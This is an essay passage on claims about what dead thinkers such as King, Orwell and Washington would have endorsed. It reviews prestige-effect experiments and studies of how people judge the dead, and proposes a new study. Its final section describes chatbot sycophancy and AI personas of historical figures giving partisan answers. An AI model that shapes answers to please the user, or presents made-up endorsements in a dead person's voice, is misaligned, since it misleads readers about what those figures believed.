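The political theorist Michael Saward makes this kind of answer central to representation. In *The Representative Claim* (2006), he argues that representation consists of claims that people make and audiences accept or reject, and is not simply a result of elections. Someone making such a claim offers an audience a portrait of a group and puts forward a person or thing as standing for that portrait. An MP, for example, tells constituents what they need and presents himself as the one to provide it. The portrait is always selective, and constituents can reply, "who are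 you to tell me what I want?"

The Republican Party meant the clip to show California's voters that King opposed all racial classification and that Proposition 209 would fulfill his dream. An MP's constituents can judge how the MP portrays them, but King couldn't judge this portrayal, so other people had to reply for him. Saward warns that such claims can silence people by taking over their voice, but adds that they can also give people an identity from which to dissent. The clip did some of both, since the party used King's voice in a way his widow rejected, and a newspaper responded by printing what he had said about compensatory treatment.

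Saward argues in *Making Representations* that a representative claim gains democratic legitimacy when an appropriate constituency accepts it under certain conditions, and that theorists should not decide the matter from outside. It is hard to say who King's appropriate constituency would be. His family and former colleagues have one answer, and Connerly gave another when he said that King belonged to everybody. Either group might be able to decide who may carry on King's work, but even a unanimous vote could not make it true that he opposed affirmative action, because that depends on what he thought.

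### What the law protects

The law does little to protect the dead from false claims of endorsement. In the United States and England, relatives generally can't sue for defamation of someone who has died. Germany makes it a crime to disparage the memory of the dead, but false claims of endorsement are usually flattering. Even living people would struggle to win a libel case against someone who merely guessed that they would support a ballot measure, but they are better protected because they can publicly deny it.

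Many American states also recognise a right of publicity, which lets people control the use of their name and likeness and in some states passes to their heirs. In a 1982 case about plastic busts of King, Georgia's highest court held that the right passes to heirs there. These rights mainly cover advertising and merchandise, though some newer laws extend to digital replicas. California's statute on the publicity rights of the dead exempts political campaigns, which helps explain why King's estate relied on copyright in 1996. If the Republicans had replaced the clip with an announcer saying that King would have voted for Proposition 209, the estate would have had no copyright claim.

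## Whether a revered name persuades an audience

California's Republicans presumably expected King's voice to win votes for Proposition 209, while Ward Connerly thought it would energise opponents. We can't tell from the vote who was right, because the commercial aired without the clip. But psychologists have been putting famous names on statements since the 1930s to measure the *prestige effect*, the change in agreement that a name causes.

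### Jefferson, Lenin and a little rebellion

In 1936 the American psychologist Irving Lorge studied how far people agreed with a list of quotations. One was Thomas Jefferson's claim, from a 1787 letter, that "a little rebellion, now and then, is a good thing", and as necessary in politics as storms are in nature. Some participants saw it attributed to Lenin instead. People agreed with it more when they thought it was Jefferson's, as Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014) recount in *Investigating variation in replicability*.

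The psychologist Solomon Asch argued in 1948 that the name attached to a quotation can change what people take it to mean. He had asked students to explain the quotation about rebellion. When it was attributed to Jefferson, they tended to take "rebellion" to mean political agitation or peaceful change. When it was attributed to Lenin, they took it to mean revolution. Asch argued that the two groups were judging different statements, so their different judgments didn't show that anyone had deferred to Jefferson.

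Asch's students were fairly sensible, because the sentence is vague and an author's other opinions are good evidence of what a vague sentence means. They may still have read Jefferson too charitably, since he was writing about an armed uprising of Massachusetts farmers.

An extrapolated endorsement can change the meaning of a proposal in the same way, but with less justification. Suppose a minister says that Orwell would have supported a coming war. A listener may picture a war to free people from a tyrant, because that is the kind of war she can imagine Orwell supporting. But she can't infer from Orwell's opinions what kind of war the minister has in mind, so she may agree to the war because she imagines it to be better than the one being proposed.

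### Washington and bin Laden

Klein's team repeated Lorge's test in 2013 as part of Many Labs, a project in which 36 groups of participants, 25 of them American, took part in the same set of short psychology experiments. Participants saw the quotation with the name of either George Washington or Osama bin Laden. Among the 6,325 people who answered, those who saw Washington's name agreed more, by 0.32 standard deviations (99% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.39). If the answers follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who saw Washington's name will agree more than a randomly chosen person who saw bin Laden's about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if the names made no difference.

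Only 17 of the 36 groups showed a statistically significant difference on their own, and none showed a significant difference in the opposite direction. Most groups had around a hundred people, too few to detect an effect of this size reliably. The effect was somewhat weaker outside the United States. This could be because people elsewhere revere Washington less, though they may also have had milder feelings about bin Laden.

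The experiment shows that names matter, but it can't show what reverence adds, because nobody saw the quotation without a name. People might have agreed with an unsigned version as much as they agreed with Washington's, in which case the whole difference came from their aversion to bin Laden. The whole difference could also have come from Washington's name. Klein and colleagues wanted to know whether the old finding would replicate, and two names were enough to test that.

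### Presidents' names on good and bad arguments

Fong, Malhotra and Margalit (2019), in *Political Legacies*, included a version with no name attached. They asked American participants to rank five arguments for a policy from most to least convincing. The set for balancing the federal budget included a respectable argument (a balanced budget spares future generations from paying for the present one's overspending) and a silly one (if the government doesn't balance its budget, ordinary people won't balance theirs).

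One group of participants saw all five arguments with no name attached. A second group saw the respectable argument introduced with the statement that when President Clinton signed the Balanced Budget Act of 1997, "one justification was" the burden on future generations. A third group saw the same introduction attached to the silly argument. The researchers did the same with Ronald Reagan and tax cuts for the wealthy, where the silly argument was that lower taxes would reduce the workload of tax collectors.

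A president's name raised the bad arguments by an average of 0.54 places in the ranking, but the good ones by only 0.03.

This is what the sceptic feared when warning that readers let a thinker's reputation fill the gaps in an argument, but part of it could have more innocent explanations. An argument that most people already rank first or second out of five can't rise much. Besides the name, participants also learned from the introduction that Congress had passed a law and that somebody had once offered this reason for it. That is some evidence that the reason is less silly than it looks, and it might have helped even if an obscure official had signed the law.

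The effects were larger on issues people associate with the president. Clinton's name raised support for balanced budgets more than for school uniforms, and Reagan's raised support for tax cuts more than for gun control, although Clinton had also supported school uniforms and Reagan had also supported gun control. The names also had a larger effect on members of the president's own party. This fits the view that a speaker who invokes a hero is appealing to people who already revere him, but loyalty may not be the reason, because a Democrat who wants roughly what Clinton wanted has a reason to give more weight to Clinton's judgment.

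The texts described things the presidents had done, so they weren't extrapolated endorsements, and Clinton was alive and could have objected. But the silly arguments come close in one respect, because it is hard to believe that Reagan cut taxes to give tax collectors an easier week. The phrase "one justification was" doesn't identify who gave the justification, and a hurried reader will probably assume Reagan did. Participants also read that the 1981 tax act had cut the top rate from 50% to 28%, but that act cut it from 70% to 50%, and the later cut came in 1986. I doubt many participants noticed the error.

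People who hear such a claim usually have little to check it against. In a separate survey, Fong and colleagues asked Americans what they remembered about recent politicians. Of their memories of presidents, 56% were biographical details and only about 16% concerned policy. Someone who mainly remembers that Reagan had been an actor can't easily tell whether he would have supported a particular tax bill. Some people do object to such claims. In a Reddit comment the researchers collected, a user complains about Republicans who claim Theodore Roosevelt as their own when the party had "pretty much booted out" the man.

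### Perón in Argentina

Ranking arguments takes a few minutes, so it can't show how long a name's effect lasts. Andrews-Lee and Liu (2021), in *The Language of Legacies*, instead studied more than 700 speeches given from 2008 to 2013 by Cristina Fernández de Kirchner, then president of Argentina. She mentioned Juan Perón, the founder of her party, who died in 1974, more often as her approval ratings fell.

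The effect of invoking a revered name is hard to measure. If a president brings up Perón whenever she is unpopular, the mentions will coincide with bad ratings even if they help her. Andrews-Lee and Liu therefore used a survey from the Latin American Public Opinion Project as a natural experiment. They found that opinion of the president improved temporarily after she mentioned Perón, but only among her own supporters.

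Andrews-Lee and Liu describe this as priming, which they distinguish from persuasion. On their account, the speeches made supporters nostalgic, distracted them from the government's poor performance and led them to judge the president by other standards, without changing anyone's mind about the economy. In bad times, the president mentioned only those dead leaders (and their spouses) for whom her supporters felt some affection.

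This is good evidence that invoking the dead appeals mostly to their admirers, though the survey measured opinion of a president, not agreement with a conclusion. A Peronist who felt warmer towards Fernández de Kirchner for a while may not have changed his mind about her policies.

The tactic has limits even for winning over supporters. Andrews-Lee and Liu think a leader who keeps pointing to a predecessor finds it harder to build her own legacy. In the chapter *The Reactivation of Charismatic Attachments*, Andrews-Lee (2021) argues that a founder's successors need bold and initially impressive policies as well as a symbolic link to the founder. But a campaign commercial only has to work until the polls close, so a brief effect can be enough if the timing is right.

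### King in Congress

On the King holiday in January 2020, Kellyanne Conway, an adviser to President Trump, said she didn't think it was "within Dr. King's vision" to drag Americans through an impeachment when the Senate wasn't going to remove Trump. Dietrich and Hayes (2022), in *Race and Symbolic Politics in the US Congress*, use her remark to introduce their work on how politicians invoke the civil rights movement. They pair it with a 2021 remark by Kevin McCarthy, the Republican leader in the House, that critical race theory "goes against everything Martin Luther King has ever told us".

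In *Symbols of the Struggle* (2023), the two political scientists report an experiment that tested such references. According to Washington University in St. Louis' *Black legislators talk more about race, and it works*, 1,031 people took part, half of them black and half white. Each saw what looked like a screenshot of a speech in the House of Representatives, with a transcript. The researchers randomly varied whether the speech used symbols such as King or Rosa Parks, whether it was about civil rights or energy, and whether the speaker was black or white.

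Black participants thought better of speakers of either race who used the symbols. But white politicians who misused one, for instance by bringing King into a speech about the climate crisis, risked a backlash. Participants punished black politicians less consistently for this. Hayes suggests that black voters trust black politicians enough to let them stretch a symbol's meaning.

The researchers also found that, in real elections, Black turnout was higher in districts whose representatives regularly used such symbols. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because those districts may differ in other ways, such as how hard the local parties work to get people to vote.

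The backlash is encouraging because it shows that people don't applaud every mention of King's name. But they seem to be checking whether the subject suits King, which is a much easier test than whether he would have agreed. Conway's remark fails that test, while McCarthy's passes because it is about race, and a listener who knows one line of the "I Have a Dream" speech may find it convincing. A listener who also knows that King wanted society to do "something special" for black Americans will at least see that McCarthy's "everything" is too strong. Matching the subject to the thinker also made the presidents' names more effective in the ranking experiment. Audiences may therefore be most likely to accept a misrepresentation of a thinker when it concerns his own subject.

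### Whether people think better of the dead

Most of the names in these studies belonged to dead people, so the results don't show whether death itself makes a name more persuasive. Reagan was dead and Clinton alive, but they differed in too many other ways for a useful comparison. Psychologists have tested the related question of whether people think better of someone after learning that the person has died.

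Scott Allison and Dafna Eylon began this work in 2005 with a story about a fictional businessman, Erik Sullivan, who founded a company in 1937 and made it highly profitable. Half the readers learned at the end that Sullivan had died in 1985, and half that he was still alive. Those who thought he was dead judged him a better leader and found him more inspiring. *The Death Positivity Bias* (Chandaman, 2025), a doctoral thesis from the University of Southampton, reviews this and later studies. In one later study, Allison and colleagues had coders rate press articles about eight celebrities, including Richard Nixon. The coders rated 76% of the articles published after the celebrities' deaths as positive, compared with 58% of those published during their lives.

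The effect also extends to people who aren't famous. In *Reasoning about Dead Agents Reveals Possible Adaptive Trends*, Bering, McLeod and Shackelford asked people for their impressions of three strangers in photographs. They asked again a week later, after announcing that one of the three had died over the weekend. Ratings of the man reported dead went up, while ratings of the other two stayed the same.

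A real case from Poland is more dramatic. In polls that Chandaman cites from a 2020 paper by Drzewiecka and Cwalina, 35% of Poles viewed President Lech Kaczyński positively and 65% negatively in mid-2008. He died in a plane crash in April 2010. A month later 65% viewed him positively, and two years after that 57% still did. The crash also killed dozens of other officials and put the country in mourning, so we can't attribute the whole change to his being dead. But anyone who wanted to cite him in support of a policy had a much more popular name to use after the crash than before it.

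The abstract of a 2009 paper by Allison and colleagues, which a blog reprinted under the title *Do we regard people more favorably after they die?*, reports that people judged moral leaders to be more moral after death, and immoral leaders to be more immoral. They also judged reformed leaders more favorably if those leaders were dead, an effect the researchers named after St. Augustine. King and Orwell, whom most people already admire, should gain from this, while a disgraced politician's support should carry less weight after the politician dies.

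Eylon and Allison found that people's opinions about the dead are also harder to change than their opinions about the living. Participants read about a woman who had done something moral or immoral and then either died or lived on. When they later received information that contradicted their first impression, those who thought she was dead revised it less. The result was the same in a second experiment about real people.

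Impressions of what a dead person believed may be just as hard to correct. Many Americans know King mainly from one speech, and reading his remarks on compensatory treatment in a newspaper might not change their view of what he believed. However, Eylon and Allison tested opinions about whether someone was good, and people could learn that King favoured special treatment without thinking worse of him. Whether the result also applies to impressions of a person's beliefs would need to be tested.

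### What kind of respect death adds

We can think someone kind and brave without wanting their advice on arms control. So it matters which qualities people credit to a dead thinker.

In *Dying for Charisma*, Steffens, Peters and colleagues tested whether death makes leaders seem more charismatic. They gave 392 Americans a short biography of Richard Din, a real scientist who had worked on a vaccine against a dangerous bacterium. Only one version said that he had died, from a disease caused by the bacterium he was studying. Participants who read that version rated his charisma 6.15 out of 7, against 5.93 from the others, a difference of 0.28 standard deviations. Dying that way could make anyone seem more dedicated, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of dying from the effect of dying for a cause.

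The researchers therefore looked at 48 heads of state who died in office between 2000 and 2013, probably few of them as heroically. The typical share of news items about a leader that mentioned charisma doubled after the leader's death, from 0.29% to 0.58%. It rose for 27 leaders, fell for 13 and stayed the same for eight. When the researchers compared only the year before each death with the year after, the share rose for 29 leaders and fell for two. This suggests that journalists weren't just using the word more often as time went on.

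Participants who knew Din was dead also saw him as more closely connected to America, and Steffens and colleagues think this partly explains why he seemed more charismatic. If they are right, death helps turn a person into a symbol of the group, as it did with Lincoln.

Chandaman's own experiments give the most detailed picture of what people credit to the dead. Earlier researchers had mostly used business leaders, politicians and celebrities, often with fewer than 130 participants. Chandaman used ordinary people whom the participants had never heard of. The first of seven experiments gave a bland description of such a person and found no effect of death, though it was rather small. The other six used descriptions with good and bad points, and participants rated the dead person more favourably overall. Pooling those six, the differences in standard deviations were:

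| Quality | Advantage of the dead over the living |
|---|---|
| Respect | 0.48 |
| Liking | 0.37 |
| Warmth | 0.35 |
| Morality | 0.32 |
| Competence | 0.17 |

The overall advantage was 0.42, or 0.37 without the largest experiment. It didn't depend on whether the person was British or foreign, and it remained when participants had just read a text criticising the custom of not speaking ill of the dead.

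Competence, the quality that matters most for an appeal to expertise, came last. Death seems to do little to make a stranger look knowledgeable but more to make them look worthy of respect, which is closer to the kind of authority Locke described.

This may not hold for famous thinkers. Readers of the Sullivan story did judge the dead man a better businessman, and in an experiment by Drzewiecka and Cwalina, people rated dead fictional Polish politicians as more competent than living ones. Perhaps death raises people's opinion of whatever quality they already valued in someone, so it might make Orwell seem a better judge of politics. Chandaman also points out that the word *respect* may have reminded some participants that they are supposed to respect the dead.

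### From the person to the claim

All these ratings are of people. The added respect for a thinker can persuade people of a conclusion only if it carries over to the claim, and the little evidence on whether it does is mixed. Allison and Eylon found that readers who thought Sullivan was dead also thought his company more successful and expected it to have a better future. But when the psychologists Tsutsumida and Shiraiwa showed people a painting, it made no difference whether they said the artist was dead, retired or still working. Chandaman notes that their sample was small. A policy seems more like a painting than a company, since people can examine it for themselves.

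A rough calculation suggests that any direct effect of a thinker's death on agreement is slight. If people's regard for Washington and for bin Laden differs by three standard deviations, and agreement rises in proportion to regard, then that gap in regard raised agreement by 0.32 standard deviations in the Many Labs test. Death raises regard by about 0.4 standard deviations, so it should raise agreement by about 0.32 × 0.4 / 3, or 0.04. An experiment would need close to 10,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting an effect that small. The gap of three standard deviations is a guess, and agreement may not rise in proportion to regard, but even if the true effect were twice as large, few people would change their minds because a thinker had died.

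A thinker's death may still help a claimant, mainly because the thinker can't deny the endorsement and admirers have years to forget whatever made the thinker unpopular. Experiments that tell people a stranger has just died don't test either effect.

### An experiment on "would have supported"

None of the experiments described here tested how people respond to a claim that a dead person *would have* supported something, though such a test would not be hard to run. Washington and bin Laden appeared as the people quoted, the presidents as signers of laws, and King as a symbol in a speech.

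The main difficulty is finding a fair comparison. To learn whether people discount an extrapolated endorsement, we need to compare it with a real one for the same conclusion, but a thinker can't have both endorsed a proposal and never commented on it. King's guaranteed income offers a way round this. Researchers could tell one group that King called for such an income in 1967, and tell another only that he would have supported it. Both statements are true, although the second leaves out the best evidence for it. Everyone would read the same short argument for the policy, with one of these additions:

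| Group | What the researchers add to the argument |
|---|---|
| No name | Nothing |
| Real quotation | King's own words from 1967 |
| Extrapolated endorsement | "Martin Luther King would have supported this" |
| Living endorser | A statement that a respected living person supports it |
| Extrapolation to the living | A statement that the same living person would support it |

Participants would then say how far they agreed with the policy. The gap between the first two groups would measure the effect of King's real support, and the gap between the second and third would show how much people discount a guess. If the second gap is close to zero, people are treating "would have supported" like "supported". "King would have supported this" differs from a living person's endorsement both because King is dead and because the claim is a guess. Adding the fifth group lets researchers separate the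 effects of these two differences.

The living endorser should be someone who actually supports a guaranteed income and whom participants respect about as much as King, but such a person may not exist. A better study would use several living and several dead figures, measure beforehand how much each participant respects them, and adjust for that in the analysis. It would also test several policies, since otherwise the results might apply only to King.

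Fong and colleagues' finding about weak arguments is worth retesting here. Half of each group could read a good argument for the policy and half a poor one. Participants should rate the argument on a long scale, rather than rank it against others, so that a good argument's rating has room to rise.

Such a study would need many participants. If the effect of King's name is half the difference between Washington's and bin Laden's, or 0.16 standard deviations, about 600 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting it. To detect that people discount a guess by half, researchers would need nearly 2,500 in each group, or more than 12,000 in all, about twice as many as in the Many Labs test.

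A second experiment could test whether audiences can tell good extrapolations from bad ones. One group would read that King would have wanted a guaranteed income for people who lose their jobs to AI, which his record supports well. Another would read that he would have preferred cash payments to public jobs, which his record leaves open. The researchers would first need to measure each proposal's popularity without his name. If adding the name then raised support for both equally, people would be responding to King's reputation and not to the evidence about his views. Defenders of extrapolation should hope that the name adds more support to the first proposal. Someone who thinks these claims are appeals to loyalty would expect the name to sway only King's admirers.

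A week later, the researchers should also ask participants whether King ever called for the policy used in the second experiment. If many who read only that he "would have" wanted it now remember him calling for it, they have turned the claimant's guess into King's own statement, which is about as close as an experiment could come to observing authority laundering. Following Asch, the researchers should also ask participants to describe the policy in their own words, to see whether King's name led them to imagine a more generous version. They would then have to tell everyone what King really said.

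Finally, half the participants could give their opinions in private, and the other half could give theirs expecting to discuss them with a group. If King's name raised agreement only among those who expected a discussion, that would support Locke's explanation that they still had doubts but were embarrassed to be seen disagreeing with King.

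## When an AI system gives the dead thinker's answer

In the prestige experiments, participants read a statement with a famous name beside it. AI systems can now show the famous person speaking the words, or answer questions as that person. Sometimes a human writer extrapolates what the person would have said, and the software supplies only a face and a voice. In other cases, the software also writes the answer.

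### A slogan for John Adams

In June 2025 PragerU, a conservative organisation that makes short educational videos, launched a series of AI-generated talking portraits of people from the American Revolution. Visitors to a White House exhibit could scan a code to watch them, according to 404 Media's *White House Partners With PragerU to Make AI-Slopified Founding Fathers*. In one video, which the White House also published online as *John Adams* (2025), the second president says that "facts do not care about our feelings". The commentator Ben Shapiro made a version of that line famous and used it as the title of a 2017 PragerU video that WBUR (2026) describes.

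Adams did once say something similar. In 1770, defending British soldiers who had fired on a Boston crowd, he told the jury that facts are "stubborn things", which our wishes and passions cannot alter. He might well have accepted the slogan in its literal sense. But he was asking his neighbours to put aside their anger and be fair to men they hated, whereas Shapiro uses the line against the left. Gizmodo noticed that the voice in the video says "our feelings" while the captions read "your feelings". Adams had said "our" in court, and changing it to "your" turns his appeal into a rebuke. A viewer who recognises the slogan will probably conclude that Adams would have sided with Shapiro, but nothing in the trial speech supports that.

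In NPR's *‘Founders Museum’ from White House and PragerU blurs history, AI-generated fiction* (2025), Brendan Gillis of the American Historical Association objects that viewers can't always tell which words come from the historical figure and which from the scriptwriter. PragerU's chief executive, Marissa Streit, replies that the portrayals are careful interpretations grounded in letters, speeches and other writings of the period. Both could be right. A historian interpreting Adams writes in their own voice and marks the quotations, but in PragerU's video Adams speaks both the quotations and the interpretation.

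A script can also mislead viewers about someone's politics by making her bland, even if no single line is false. The historian Karin Wulf told NPR that the video of Mercy Otis Warren, a writer of the Revolution, gives her mild remarks about patriotism and liberty. The real Warren was a severe critic of the founders, and compared America to a restless youth who had left its parent's control too early.

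The videos reached a larger audience in 2026 through Freedom 250, the nonprofit that led the Trump administration's plans for the country's 250th anniversary. Bader (2026), in *Taxpayer-Funded 250th Anniversary Group Pushes AI Slop to Whitewash US History*, reports that it shared an AI Adams who uses modern right-wing catchphrases. Asmelash and Brown (2026), in *Trump’s Freedom 250 gives the founders an AI glow-up*, report that its online gallery links PragerU's videos to AI portraits in which every man wears a nearly identical blue coat. The historian Zara Anishanslin told them that the portraits make the founders look united in ideology and politics. They weren't united, and Adams and Jefferson fought a bitter election in 1800. The matching portraits make it look unnecessary to count the signers one by one, as Lincoln had to do at Cooper Union.

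### Glenn Beck's George Washington

In December 2025 the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck previewed George AI, a chatbot that appears on screen as George Washington in a black T-shirt. It composes its own answers, unlike those portraits, whose lines people wrote. Mediaite's *Glenn Beck Posts Utterly Bizarre Sit-Down Interview With George Washington AI Bot* quotes the promise that Beck's team had built it from founding-era writings only. Distractify's *Glenn Beck Created a Super Jacked AI Version of George Washington* reports that Beck also said his team could feed in a bill and ask whether the founders would call it constitutional.

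The New Republic's *The Reason Why Glenn Beck Made a Weird AI George Washington* describes Beck's interview with the chatbot. Beck asked what America's biggest problem was, then interrupted the formal reply to ask for something simpler. The chatbot offered 29 documented points, but he interrupted again and asked for today's language. The chatbot then answered that the problem was moral, that Americans had drifted from the virtues that make liberty possible, and that the cure lay in homes, schools and hearts. The magazine thought this answer sounded exactly like Beck.

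It also sounds a little like Washington, who called religion and morality indispensable supports of political prosperity in his Farewell Address of 1796. But in the sentence that Beck first cut off, which Mediaite quotes, the chatbot began by saying that the greatest danger lay "not in foreign arms or political faction". Washington warned against faction at length in the Address, and called the spirit of party the worst enemy of popular governments.

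In another video, Beck's Washington approves of America's alliance with Israel and of the war the two countries launched against Iran. *Founding Fathers change their minds, lose their fingers in AI videos* (Rabey, 2026) contrasts this with the Farewell Address's advice to "steer clear of permanent alliances". The contrast isn't quite decisive, because the address allows temporary alliances in extraordinary emergencies. But the address also warns against habitual fondness for any foreign nation, and an honest answer would at least have told viewers that these passages make Washington's approval doubtful.

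Limiting a chatbot to old documents can't solve this problem. Beck says an "electric fence" keeps outside information away from George AI. If the fence kept out everything since Washington's death in 1799, the chatbot would have no record that the state of Israel exists. It can't answer without facts about the present, which come either from the user's question or from the modern text that developers use to train language models. Whoever supplies those facts has the same freedom as a claimant who brings Orwell up to date on the 1980s. Beck also chose the old documents. He included thousands of sermons because he believes that almost everything in the Declaration of Independence and the Bill of Rights came from the pulpit.

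Anyone can make an AI Washington with different opinions. Marks mentions in a newsletter about Washington and history that someone posted a rival version of the interview within weeks. In August 2026 President Trump posted an AI video of himself showing Washington round a finished White House ballroom and thanking him for his ideas. The Poke's *Donald Trump posted an AI video of him showing George Washington around* (2026) collects the replies, including one from a self-described concerned Republican who wrote that Washington would "absolutely despise" Trump. The historian Simon Schama used better evidence of Washington's taste than the video offers when he remarked sarcastically that the owner of tiny Mount Vernon would obviously have been impressed.

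### From a leading question to "even King would agree"

With a chatbot, a private user can do in a few minutes what Beck did. Suppose someone who wants the government to replace public jobs with cash payments asks, "Why would Martin Luther King have preferred cash to public jobs?" The question assumes that King would have preferred cash, but his record leaves that choice open. The chatbot can find genuine quotations that support cash, and equally genuine ones that support jobs if someone asks the opposite question.

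The user then asks for something shorter, and the qualifications are the easiest words to cut. Someone posts a screenshot of the result without the question that produced it. A reader may then tell a friend that even King would have chosen cash, and neither of them knows that a supporter of cash payments wrote the question.

Chatbots make this worse through *sycophancy*, a tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear. Researchers could measure how much it distorts answers about dead thinkers by repeatedly asking a chatbot what Orwell would think of nuclear disarmament, varying only the user's stated politics. If the answer changes with the user's politics, the chatbot isn't basing it on Orwell's essays.

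Even a chatbot with no such tendency would give varied answers, since language models usually choose their words partly at random. Suppose a chatbot says in only 20% of its answers that Orwell would have supported disarmament, and that each answer is independent. A user who asks up to ten times has about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of getting that answer at least once. This is the same kind of selection as looking through five authors for one who supports a war, but it is harder to detect, because a critic can notice that an essay on disarmament leaves out Bertrand Russell but can't see the answers that the user deleted.

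### Why the answer looks impartial

Readers of *Harper's* knew that Podhoretz edited *Commentary*, and could discount his claims about what Orwell would have thought. A chatbot has no party or magazine, so its claims about Orwell can look like the result of a neutral search. This impression is sometimes partly right, because a system that answers a plainly worded question with the whole record available may project less than a partisan essayist. But the chance of projection depends on the user's question, the developer's instructions and the choice of documents, and someone reading a screenshot of the answer sees none of these.

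A chatbot's answer is more informative when it contradicts what the user evidently wanted to hear, for the same reason that Russell Kirk's refusal to claim Orwell was more informative. Unfortunately, a user who wanted Orwell's support has little reason to post such an answer.

A chatbot that answers in the first person also drops the words "would have", which warn the reader that the endorsement is extrapolated. A chatbot playing Orwell writes *I support this*, as Orwell might have written in a real endorsement. Wright State University offers chatbots of the founders that it describes as grounded in their writings, "with context for the modern world". The extrapolation happens in that context, and the user hears it in the same synthetic voice as the rest. Cicero marked the change more clearly in 56 BC, when he spoke as Clodia's ancestor and then told her that he had stopped.

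A video may also affect what people later remember. Rini and Cohen's *Deepfakes, Deep Harms* (2022) describes an experiment in which people chose their favourite brands and posed for photographs with them. The researchers later showed them doctored photographs with different brands, and many participants said that those were their favourites. If a fake picture can mislead people about their own preferences, some viewers of the Adams video will probably remember the slogan as something he said. Nobody seems to have tested this with historical figures, but the follow-up to the King experiment could easily include such a test.

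### A model of Daniel Dennett

In 2022 Eric Schwitzgebel, David Schwitzgebel and Anna Strasser tested whether a language model could pass for a particular philosopher. They further trained GPT-3, an OpenAI model that is now long out of date, on the works of Daniel Dennett, an American philosopher of mind. They then asked the model and Dennett, who was still alive, the same ten philosophical questions. For each question they collected four answers from the model, without picking the best ones, and asked people to find Dennett's among the five.

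Twenty-five experts on Dennett's work picked out his answer 51% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing and the 80% that the researchers had predicted. On two of the ten questions, the experts chose one of the model's answers more often than Dennett's own. The 302 readers of philosophy blogs did about as well as the experts. The 98 ordinary research participants, who had to pick out a human philosopher's answer, did little better than chance.

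This shows that the model could imitate Dennett well enough to fool experts about half the time, but not that its answers matched his views. An expert who picks a machine's answer has judged that it sounds like Dennett, and an answer can sound like him while getting his position wrong. An awkward sentence can also state his view exactly. Dennett himself could tell whether an answer matched his views, and he said that he would have signed a few of the best machine answers as they stood and that a few others were nonsense.

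The questions also covered subjects Dennett had published on for decades, such as whether a robot could have beliefs. Even a perfect score would have shown little about questions he had never considered. A test of prediction would need a new question, a forecast of Dennett's position made before anyone asked him, and then his answer. Researchers could have run that test until he died in April 2024, and they can still run it with living philosophers.

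Newer models write much better than GPT-3, so they would presumably fool more experts. This makes false endorsements harder to spot, because clumsy prose used to be a useful warning.

### Models that know how things turned out

Researchers who want to simulate people of the past face a problem that didn't arise with Dennett, because models trained on the modern internet have learned from text about later events. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) found no evidence that instructions alone could get leading models to write convincingly as if they belonged to an earlier period. Extra training on period texts improved the style, but the study concluded that this was still inadequate for historical research.

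The same study examined GPT-1914, a small model trained only on books published between 1880 and 1914. It was free of later ideas, but its prose was less fluent and coherent than real writing of the time. Models have become far more capable since the study and may imitate period prose better. But a more capable modern model has also learned more about what came after 1914, all of which has to be kept out of its answers.

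An Orwell model trained only on text from before his death would have to be given information about 1983 before it could comment on that year. A modern model already has that information, but it was trained on Orwell's own work alongside claims by Podhoretz, Hitchens and many columnists about what he would think. A chatbot asked what Orwell would think may return an average of their opinions, and if its answers are posted online, later models may be trained on them.

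*AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026) explains why such errors are hard to catch. No one alive today was an adult before about 1930, so even a good historian can't recognise a faithful simulation of earlier social life from experience. Researchers have to compare it with the incomplete surviving record. The paper also cites work in which models asked to write as members of minority groups often fell back on stereotypes. A simulated Orwell might similarly talk constantly about Big Brother and show none of the interests that led him to write essays on seaside postcards and how to make tea.

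### Denials from the living and the dead

Rini and Cohen are mainly concerned with what fake recordings do to living people. They start from a legend about Lyndon Johnson, who supposedly told an aide to spread an obscene and unbelievable rumour about an opponent so that the opponent would have to deny it. They argue that the opponent is harmed even if everyone believes his denial, because someone has illegitimately forced him to say something he didn't want to say. They call this *illocutionary harm*. They think it is more than embarrassment or a damaged reputation, because compelled speech, such as the self-criticisms that Mao's government made people write, abuses people as speakers.

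The argument also applies to accurate fakes. In 2001 a tabloid published photographs of the actress Portia de Rossi with her girlfriend, when de Rossi didn't want to discuss her sexuality. She could still avoid reporters. Rini and Cohen imagine a deepfake from that year in which she announces that she is a lesbian. The announcement would have been true, but she would have had to confirm or deny it in public. Similarly, an AI video of a living novelist endorsing a candidate she privately supports would force her to reveal a choice she wanted to keep private.

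Orwell escapes this harm because nobody can force him to issue a denial, but living people then have to respond instead. WBHM's *OpenAI blocks MLK Jr. videos on Sora after ‘disrespectful depictions’* reports that after OpenAI released its video app Sora 2 in 2025, users made fake videos of King stealing from a grocery store and speeding away from the police. His daughter Bernice publicly objected, and his estate complained to the company. On 16 October, OpenAI and the estate announced a pause on videos of King, according to UNC Law's *Sora 2 and the Deepfake Dilemma* (2025).

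In a statement quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Halts Depictions of MLK After ‘Disrespectful’ Videos* (2025), OpenAI recognised strong free speech interests in depicting historical figures but gave families the final say over the figures' likenesses. Engadget's *OpenAI suspends Sora depictions of Martin Luther King Jr. following a request* reports that representatives of other historical figures could ask for the same treatment. The philosophical case for this is that people have authority over the use of their image. *Deepfakes at face value* argues that a deepfake can wrong someone by subverting that authority even if it does no harm. It is as hard to say whether any such authority survives death as it is to say whether the dead can be wronged at all.

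The pause was a sensible response to insults, but it does little to prevent false endorsements. It covered King's face and voice in one app, so it doesn't affect written answers in his name. It would also have stopped a teacher from making a video in which King speaks his own words about special treatment for black Americans. And it protects only the dead whose heirs complain.

### Good uses and better answers

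Defenders of these systems can point to FoundersChat, which the historian Mark L. Thompson built on the collected papers of seven founders and launched on 4 July 2026. In the University of Groningen's *AI gives US Founding Fathers back their voices* (2026), Thompson says people can search those papers by asking simple questions. The answers cite and link to the original documents, and the system indicates when the papers can't support an answer, as with abortion rights. A student who would never open an edition of Madison's letters may follow one of those links.

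A system that can search everything a writer published could also help critics. Armstrong had to count Orwell's references to Hitler from an index. A chatbot could gather the passages in seconds, and put Orwell's 1942 letter on pacifism beside the 1944 column in which he partly retracted it. In a classroom, an argument with a simulated Locke can be as harmless as the imaginary conversations Rorty defended, provided that students know the answers come from an AI system.

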